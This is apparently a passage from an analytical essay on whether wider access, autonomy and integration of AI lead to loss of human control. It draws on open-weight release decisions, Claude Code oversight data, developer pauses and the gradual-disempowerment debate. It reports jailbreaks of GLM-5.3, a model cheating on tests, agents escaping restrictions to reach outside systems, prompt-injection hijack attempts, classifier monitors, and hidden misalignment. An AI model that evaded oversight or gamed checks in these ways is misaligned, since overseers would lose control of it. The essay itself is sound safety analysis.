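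A company that runs a model on its own servers can later restrict or withdraw access to it. In June the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and biological misuse. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes that loss as permanent.

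Companies that sell access have mostly published models weaker than their best, which suggests that the third link is not strong. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before its flagship, GPT-5. On an index of general ability compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. The open model was about level with o3-mini, which OpenAI had released in January. Google publishes its Gemma models but keeps Gemini on its servers. Meta went from publishing the weights of its Llama models to offering Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only through its own service.

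Revenue explains this pattern. It gives a company a reason to move from testers to customers, but also a reason not to give away what those customers pay for. The pressure toward wider access is therefore not steady across the four links, and a critic who multiplies their probabilities should not assume that a company that passes the second link is more likely to pass the third.

The third link is much stronger for developers that already publish their weights. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, published GLM-5.2 in June and announced GLM-5.3 in August. Z.ai wrote on the *GLM-5.3* download page that the new model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected partners tested the model, and acknowledged that it could not control what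 people did with them after release. It then published them.

The two weeks may have improved the safeguards, but outside testers found them weak. Irregular, a security company, had GLM-5.3 attempt thirteen simulated attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's result also suggests that the safeguards are weak.

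Z.ai's decision is a counterexample to the automaton objection. The company saw a danger, paused, and then released the model, partly because it thought this would help defenders.

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, went further and removed data related to hacking before training its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the restrictions. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) pointed out in October that nobody outside the company could check these figures until it published the weights, which it had promised to do by 4 November.

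Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This does limit what Moonshot can publish, but the limit rises whenever another developer extends the frontier. Even the restricted K3.1 Pro scored higher than the model before it. If every developer followed the rule, open models could become steadily more dangerous without anyone breaking it, as long as one developer kept extending the frontier. A fixed limit on what a model can do would not have this problem.

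Governments could also block the third link, but so far they have done little. China's proposed ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware is still a draft open for comment. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, finds that the United States has relied on narrower measures, such as restricting what its agencies may buy. Its voluntary review of powerful models reportedly does not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

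### From open weights to mass harm

Open models have already been misused. Researchers at the security company Dream found that hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that, in tests, GLM-5.3 broke through the defences of one widely used web browser for about $1,000 a time but failed against another.

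These are attacks on computers, and the evidence about weapons that could kill thousands is much thinner. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than American models do, but building a weapon takes materials, equipment and skill as well as information. Nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty attack to an open model. The fourth link is therefore close to certain if B includes ordinary cybercrime, but still uncertain if B means mass killing.

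### If similar models spread anyway

A developer can accept all of this and still doubt that its own restraint matters. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it measured the lag from the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. If anyone can soon download an equally capable model, one developer's refusal to widen access barely changes the probability of B, and the decision rule gives that developer little reason to refuse A.

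The estimate that open models lag closed ones by four months is generous to open models. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the simulated reruns it used to allow for uncertainty. When it required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The true lag may be longer, because open models also tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two.

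The estimates for hacking are similar. AISI found that the open models it tested in mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different method and estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind. Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) describes one of the tests behind that judgement, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

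These figures show that open models catch up quickly, but not that they would do so regardless of what closed developers did. One cheap way to build a model is distillation, which means training it on another model's answers. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic alleged industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude and changed its service to make this harder. If distillation explains much of the catching up, then selling access to a closed model helps to produce the open one. This would be a route from A to B that the four links leave out, and it wouldn't require the first developer to publish anything. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of the catching up distillation explains. Z.ai says that all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same base model.

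Developers also influence one another's decisions. Z.ai's trial with vetted partners resembled the schemes that Anthropic and OpenAI had set up in April, although it lasted only two weeks. Moonshot announced its restrictions after two months of argument about GLM-5.3, but also about a week after China proposed its export controls, so it may have been responding to its government and not to its rivals. Developers seem to copy one another's restraint as well as their releases, and a developer that assumes its rivals will publish regardless may make them more likely to do so.

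### What a few months are worth

The timing of uncontrolled access matters, but the counterfactual objection is only about whether it happens. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during the months when only they could use Mythos Preview.

Suppose there are 10,000 flaws and defenders can fix 2,000 a month. If attackers get an equally good model at the start, all the flaws are open to attack at first and the last one closes after five months. The total exposure is 25,000 flaw-months, where a flaw-month is one flaw left open for one month. If attackers get the model two months later, 6,000 flaws remain and the exposure is 9,000 flaw-months. A delay of two-fifths of the repair time removes almost two-thirds of the exposure, because the most flaws are open in the early months.

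Delay helps only if defenders use the time to fix flaws as well as find them, and many organisations are slow to install fixes. Delay is also less useful against biological weapons, because human bodies can't be updated like software. A few months would help there only if governments used them for things like detecting outbreaks earlier or stockpiling treatments.

### The case for publishing

Openness has benefits that an argument about B alone leaves out. Users can run an open model privately, adapt it and study it, and nobody can take it away from them. AISI's researchers also need access to weights for some of their safety work. Being able to withdraw a hosted model makes access safer, but it also meant that people who relied on Fable 5 lost it in June. Open models therefore reduce the dependence on suppliers that worries critics of AI integration.

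Open models can help with security too. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to use American models to investigate the breach, but their guardrails blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

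Many of the benefits do not require the most dangerous abilities. A company that wants a private model to summarise contracts loses nothing if the model is bad at hacking, and Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro kept its general coding skills. Cases like Hugging Face's are harder, because defenders need the same abilities that attackers want. Vetted access could serve these defenders if approval were quick enough, and open release makes most sense where approval is too slow.

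### Where the warning is strongest

The claim that wider access leads to uncontrolled access is a weak argument against letting a few testers, or even thousands of approved customers, use a model on a company's servers. The developer can stop expanding access at each step, its revenue gives it a reason not to publish the model's weights, and what it learns from early users can show it where to stop. A critic who objects to those steps needs evidence that others are distilling the model or that vetting has become a formality.

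The claim that wider access leads to uncontrolled access is much stronger when the first step is publishing a model that seems harmless. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, and by August it had more than doubled the scores on tests of exploiting flaws by training the same base model further. Others with enough computing power could try the same with any published model, so tests at release can understate what the model will eventually be able to do. Each release also leads users to expect another and makes the next one look like a small change.

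Publishing a model gives people uncontrolled access to it, so a slippery-slope argument adds little once a developer is deciding whether to publish a model it knows is dangerous. A limit is more useful if the developer sets it before building the model. The developer could name the abilities it will not publish and the test results that would show them, and let outsiders run the tests. These tests protect people only if some result would stop the release.

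## Whether more autonomy leads to unsafe autonomy

Someone with access to an agent still has to decide how much it may do without asking her. The slippery-slope claim about autonomy is that each approval requirement people remove seems to justify removing the next, until nobody can supervise the agent and it acts beyond any limit people can enforce (B).

A user can revoke an agent's permissions in a few seconds, unlike published model weights, which nobody can recall. The claim that more autonomy leads to unsafe autonomy therefore depends on there being a reason she wouldn't revoke them. She might stop paying attention or lose the skill to judge the agent's work. The decision might also pass to the developer, which has its own reasons to continue.

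### How users extend permissions

Most of the evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used the agent in late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. The researchers could not read the sessions for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify much of what happened in them.

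Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January.

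The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests the longest turns shortened because its user base doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise agents, but in a different way. Someone who approves each action seldom needs to interrupt, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to watch it and step in. That is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Claude classified 32 per cent of interruptions as supplying missing context or corrections, and 17 per cent as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who interrupt a slow agent aren't necessarily supervising it, and the overall interruption rate doesn't show whether they interrupt when it is about to do something dangerous.

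The rise in auto-approval may also partly reflect who keeps using the product. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If all of the 20 but only 30 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the share who auto-approve rises from 20 to 40 per cent without anyone changing their settings. Following the same people over time would show how much of the rise this explains.

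Anthropic also sampled about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Some human involvement appeared in 87 per cent of actions on simple tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The pattern fits the autonomy claim, since people supervised less on the tasks that are harder to follow. However, only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 in the sample.

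### Earned trust or habit

The tests for telling earned trust from habit give mixed results for these users. Inside Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. We would expect this pattern if staff were responding to better work, although Claude was the judge of success. But among users in general, the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without the jumps we would expect when better models came out if people had been tracking reliability closely.

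A more direct test is whether people still notice a bad action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. But the article also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in a general coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it.

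About 17 per cent of testers refused a dangerous command early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after fifty or more prompts. The testers had apparently stopped reading the commands. Learning can't easily explain the fall, because fifty harmless commands are some evidence that the next will be harmless, but not when anyone who reads it can see that it is dangerous.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and those who reached fifty prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Real users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay attention when the question looks like a decision.

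Anthropic also came close to using a fresh judge when it had an AI model re-read sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, the model found that they had allowed an action that they hadn't explicitly asked for and that was about as harmful as deleting data from a live system. Anthropic makes the agent and used an AI model for the review, so people from outside the company would be better judges.

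None of these figures shows whether users check more when the agent's record gets worse. Anthropic could probably find out, but other researchers can't, because only the company has the data. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it sells the agent and used the figures in its February study to argue that regulators should not require people to approve every action.

### A machine that approves

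Anthropic responded to inattentive users by asking them less often. In auto mode, a second AI system, a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Auto mode became the default for individual and team customers on 14 August, and Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

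Under the decision rule, which compares this change with what would have happened otherwise, it is a smaller step towards B than it looks, even though the user no longer approves most actions. The testers had let through 86 per cent of the dangerous commands, so removing their approval loses little protection. Many real users weren't approving much either. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off, and by June almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule exempting some commands from approval. Many of these rules exempted any Python program. A Python program can do almost anything the user can, so a single rule can take someone most of the way to B.

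The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant approval prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. Refusing to automate approval in such a firm could make engineers more likely to run agents unsupervised.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that having people click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models with malicious instructions hidden in what the agent read, and none succeeded in auto mode. Willison doubts that any classifier could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run an ordinary-looking command that steals data. He would rather run agents without access to anything that could do harm, a limit that doesn't depend on human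 attention or a classifier's judgement.

The next extension had weaker support. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for the same customers. It said it had used its test results to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it published figures only for Claude Code. In its February study, Anthropic had warned that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test code before they release it, whereas checking an agent's work in law or medicine may take as much expertise as doing it. A good reason to let an agent run programming commands without approval doesn't necessarily justify letting it work on a client's files without approval.

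In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user therefore takes over when the agent is behaving most strangely, and after auto mode has given her little practice in judging its actions.

### How overseeing wears down the overseer

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how the more an automated system does, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need when it fails. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply her point to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They argue that the way companies now build and deploy agents makes good oversight harder, because long use of AI weakens the abilities people need to oversee it. Margaret Mitchell was also the lead author of one of the 2025 papers against full autonomy.

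Their paper relies on other people's research and contains no new experiment. The best-supported part of its argument is about human attention and judgement. People tend to accept automated suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and they are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Research has also found that experienced developers who oversee coding agents treat an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

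The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite people who report finding it harder to stay engaged, and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity. But writing an essay with a chatbot is very different from supervising an agent. The testers who missed dangerous commands after fifty prompts may only have needed a break. The drop in detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres is better evidence that skills fade, but those doctors were doing the work themselves. The paper describes no direct test, which would follow people who oversee agents for several months and measure whether they catch fewer planted errors at the end.

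The paper's most alarming conjecture, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a potential problem, is a feedback loop between training and careless approval. Developers often train models on people's ratings and measure agents by how often users approve their work. Tired users approve quickly, especially when the agent explains itself fluently. If developers count such approvals as success, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make users less careful still. Each part of this loop is plausible, and there is evidence that people prefer models that flatter them. But nobody has shown the whole loop operating in a deployed agent, and developers could break it by training on carefully checked results instead of quick approvals.

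Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise while it works. They also reply that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The first reply is good. The second is less certain, since Anthropic's experienced users do seem to have changed how they supervise agents, whether or not they supervise them well.

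Others expect better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but tired reviewers don't read explanations carefully, and an explanation can be wrong or make them trust the agent too much. Better tools also won't help if a firm rewards its reviewers for speed.

The remaining view is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can build agents that reliably do what people want. The paper argues that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences can't be the whole solution if the humans' judgement is getting worse. This seems right for now. A critic of the slippery-slope argument could still say that if an agent were good enough to need no supervision, B, the endpoint of the slope, would be harmless and the argument would fail.

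Their argument doesn't support keeping the old approval prompts. Clicking through hundreds of prompts helps wear the overseer down, so a user who refuses to give the agent any more autonomy may lose control of it anyway. They recommend fewer and better decisions: automatic checks where human judgement isn't needed, review of a whole unit of work at once, and a second reviewer for actions with serious consequences. They also suggest breaks, regular work without AI, and reviewers who gain nothing from approving.

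The most useful test of the slope that Mitchell and colleagues suggest is to plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches. Suppose a firm plants twenty a month, and its reviewer catches eighteen in January and eight in June. The firm then knows, before an accident happens, that supervision is failing, and it can rotate the reviewer or take back some of the agent's permissions. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers might use the scores for other purposes. Reviewers could also learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

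### Whether developers can stop later

Even if users can't keep autonomy from becoming unsafe, the developer might. It can change a default for every customer at once, hold back a model, or stop training the next one. It is unclear whether it would do so when stopping is expensive.

Anthropic's record gives some reason to doubt that developers will keep to limits they set in advance. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That exception covers much of the danger, because developers have the most reason to keep going when they are racing each other. The change also shows that a company can weaken a limit before reaching it.

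Companies' decisions later in the year are more encouraging. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety work. It paused training again a month later, the second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. These decisions followed a series of incidents in which AI agents in tests or training had bypassed their restrictions and reached outside systems.

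Anthropic has also slowed down, despite its weaker promise. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and for longer if safety work had not progressed enough by then. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. The delay is therefore better evidence of restraint than a pause after an accident would be.

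The automaton objection has some force here. Companies with strong commercial reasons to continue did stop for a while, and OpenAI gave its most advanced models less freedom when it resumed. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains those models without live internet access.

But the pauses were short. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's second pause lasted eleven days. The company judged its new protections good enough to resume on 1 October, though it admitted that future models might find other gaps. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than two months after holding back its predecessor. A company willing to stop for weeks may not be willing to stop for the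 years that a hard safety problem might take. The pauses also applied to models in training or awaiting release, while users' agents gained autonomy in the same months, as auto mode spread from programmers to most of Anthropic's individual and team customers.

People also have to be able to stop an agent quickly enough. In the September incident, a monitoring system flagged the agent's behaviour within fifteen minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but ending the run took about another two and a half hours. OpenAI had expected an automatic stop to work, but it didn't. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented that escape.

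How much a pause hurts a developer is disputed. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day he announced the delay. Other news may have affected the price, but there is no sign in that day's trading that investors punished the company for slowing down.

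Both companies now want rules that would also bind their competitors. Amodei has called for the government to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI proposes requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of shared thresholds. Andreessen would suspect them of commercial motives. But the proposals also suggest that neither company is confident it could keep stopping on its own, as critics who expect competition to drive the slide would predict.

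A rule of this kind would also shift the burden of proof. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a major training run of the kind OpenAI paused. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and for now the company both writes the documentation and decides whether it is good enough.

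Outsiders have begun to get a view of those decisions. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will have access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but argues that it falls short of the September promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask one of the assessors, Apollo Research, to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo will spend four months checking, among other things, whether anyone could detect from a model's reasoning that it was working against its developers. If nobody could, even a developer that intended to stop might not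 know when to do so.

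## Whether deeper integration leads to loss of human control

OpenAI and Anthropic could pause because a few executives had the authority to stop a training run, but nobody has that authority over an entire economy's use of AI. The integration claim, which ends with a society that can no longer direct its AI systems or do without them (B), is therefore harder to answer than the claim about autonomy.

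*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed defence of the claim that deeper integration leads to loss of human control. The paper's concern is that companies, governments and cultures will stop serving people once people are no longer needed. Its argument does not assume that AI systems seek power or that AI abilities suddenly jump.

### The argument, premise by premise

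Their argument comes down to five premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they depend on people's labour and consent.
2. AI systems can take over that labour, including the thinking.
3. Competition rewards whoever hands over more and penalises whoever holds back.
4. When people lose influence in one of these areas, it becomes harder to keep it in the others.
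5. Beyond some point, people cannot get their influence back.

Premise 1 is a causal claim about history. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have had reasons to educate people and give them a say. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order. Companies need customers, and most customers get their money from working. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60 per cent of national output for over a century.

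The best evidence for this premise is the rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and tends to answer less to its citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Countries with strong institutions may keep them after the need for workers falls, although Norway still needed workers after it found oil.

Premise 2 is a forecast about technology. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all mental work, which would leave displaced workers no other work to move to.

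Premise 3 is a causal claim. A company whose staff check every purchase will be slower than a rival whose AI system buys on its own. Taxes and labour laws can add to the pressure to replace staff, because they apply to people and mostly not to AI. Suppose an employee costs a firm £40,000 a year, including £6,000 in payroll tax, and an untaxed AI system could do her work for £36,000. The firm saves £4,000 by replacing her, but the government loses £6,000, so the two together are worse off even before counting her lost wages. A matching tax on the system would remove the incentive. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing income from AI, but they warn that companies will try harder to get around a rule the more it costs them.

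Premise 4 is also a causal claim. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempts to help can also backfire. If a government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income, people depend on the government for their living, and it no longer needs their taxes.

Premise 5 is a claim about lock-in, but it adds that people would have less power to force change. They have forced governments and employers to change by striking, protesting and refusing to obey orders. These methods work because somebody needs the people who use them, so the methods would become less effective as those people were needed less.

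None of the five premises is logical, though *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) contains the beginnings of a logical version. It predicts that people will hand over more decisions as AI gets smarter, until it becomes illogical to decide for themselves and get worse results. On that reasoning, if a firm should let an AI system choose its suppliers because the system chooses better, a voter should let one choose her government. But an election is supposed to register what the voter wants, and it can't do that if she isn't the one choosing. There is also a psychological element, since Kulveit and colleagues expect people to grow attached to AI companions and to take in ideas that favour AI. They also think economic growth could hide the loss of influence.

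Premise 3 is the most important because it answers the automaton objection. A manager may see where the slide leads and still lose her customers if she stops alone, much like one of Parfit's torturers. But governments have often restrained competition, for example by banning child labour, so the argument also needs premise 4, which has the least evidence, to explain why they would fail to do so here.

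### Two related warnings

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio and other scientists made the point more briefly in a paper that *Science* later published as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They warned that AI systems might not need to scheme for influence if people freely handed it over. Companies, governments and armies might have to cut back on checking AI decisions or lose to rivals that did. The danger in that passage comes mainly from AI systems with bad goals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose control even if each system did what its designers intended.

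The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative risk, in which smaller harms from AI slowly weaken society until some event makes it collapse. According to Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), these harms include manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* takes a similar view and concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen after AI has spread, by controlling how society adopts it and making sure people's needs are met.

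The two accounts differ in their steps and their endpoints. Each harm on Kasirzadeh's list is bad in itself, so people have reason to prevent it even without a slippery-slope argument. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, a step can benefit everyone who takes it, and the institutions at the end may very efficiently serve purposes that have little to do with people.

### Owners and voters

The most thorough criticism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted on an online forum. The critic finds no convincing way for everybody to lose power unless AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals people didn't intend. Even if wages fell to nothing, people would still own the data centres, factories and land, and could have AI systems invest the income from them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could take more than half of it in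 tax. As long as people have most of the money, companies that produce culture will have to please them.

The critic accepts that this would leave a small fraction of people with most of the wealth and power. That is a large concession, because most people would still lose their influence. Other people, rather than AI, would be in control at B, and that changes which remedies make sense. One suggestion in the notes is that the government give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the yearly return, so that nobody would depend on a new payment each year.

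In the discussion under the notes, Kulveit replies that people can formally hold power without having it in practice. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say over them. Ownership also depends on a state to enforce it. Another participant adds that someone who loses her savings today can still work, but would have nothing to fall back on in a world without wages.

The example of the king is poor evidence that rulers fail to notice when they lose power. As another participant points out, English kings did not lose theirs quietly and gradually. Parliament's side fought Charles I and executed him, and James II lost his throne to a rival. The history does show that a title can outlast the power that once went with it.

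*How to Count AIs* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI agents, shows more directly how ownership and decisions could separate. It suggests that agents act through registered companies with human owners, who could lose their investment if an agent caused harm. Digital signatures would let investigators trace each action to a company and its owner. But an AI system that held the company's master key could spend its money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The owner would be answerable for decisions she never made. She might still have some control if she could withhold the money and computing power that agents need to act.

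Voters who do no paid work can keep considerable influence. Politicians court pensioners, for example, because many of them vote. This counts against a strong version of premise 1, that institutions serve only people whose labour they need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries that still need workers and soldiers, and that a government that needed neither would find it easier to take votes away.

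### Whether AI would warn us

The critic also asks why presidents and chief executives would give up control when truthful AI assistants could tell them what was happening. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders could agree on limits, and a gradual change would give them time. The critic guesses, without any calculation, that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

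Kulveit responds by asking whom the assistants would be aligned to. A government's AI systems might serve the state as an institution rather than its officeholders. If they served the president personally, that would be a step from a republic towards a dictatorship. One of his co-authors adds that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI systems take over afterwards. Once some leaders had accepted it, others would have to do the same to keep up.

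The critic then tries to make the strongest case for the other side. Customers may prefer assistants that flatter them, and companies may stop selling ones that give unwelcome warnings. Governments may want assistants that justify what they already plan to do. The critic finds this scenario more convincing than expected but still unlikely, because assistants must be truthful where customers can check what they say, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects.

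The objection depends on developers being able to make truthful assistants and to know that they have done so, and at present they can't be sure of either. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that developers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A president would not know how far to trust an assistant that said all was well.

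The notes also include an argument that handing decisions to AI may not be bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might govern better, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. This supports handing over decisions that people could take back if the results were poor. It gives much weaker support for handing over decisions permanently, because nobody could then correct a mistake about how well aligned the AI was.

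### Resistance and uneven adoption

Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, objects that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, consider only the feedback that speeds up the loss of human control, although people also organise against changes they dislike. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and in 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on studios' use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. A loss of control that is both "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear, would then be less likely.

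The machine-breakers delayed the machines but did not stop them, so resistance may make a transition harder without changing its outcome. The writers did better, partly because the studios still needed them. If premise 1 is right, resistance will be most effective early, while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist. Accepting the argument is therefore a reason to set limits on integration now, though a doubter can reply that there is still time to set them.

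Differences in how fast countries adopt AI help only if the slower ones can stay slow without losing out to the faster ones. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could end up in the countries whose people have the least influence. But rich countries have kept costly labour and safety laws for generations without losing out to countries that lack them. To know whether AI is different, we would need to estimate how large an advantage countries gain by handing decisions to it. The notes include the same criticism of Kulveit and colleagues' paper in general, which discusses incentives to harm people without saying how strong they would be. Kulveit and colleagues accept that researchers still have to develop ways of measuring how much influence people are losing.

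### Which decisions people have handed over

People can delegate a task to AI without delegating a decision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, makes this distinction for individuals. It classifies delegation as moderate when, for example, a user repeatedly asks the AI what to do, typically three or more times in a conversation, rather than how to think about the choice. Having an AI system draft a routine report would not count, but having it draft one that involves significant moral or political judgements would.

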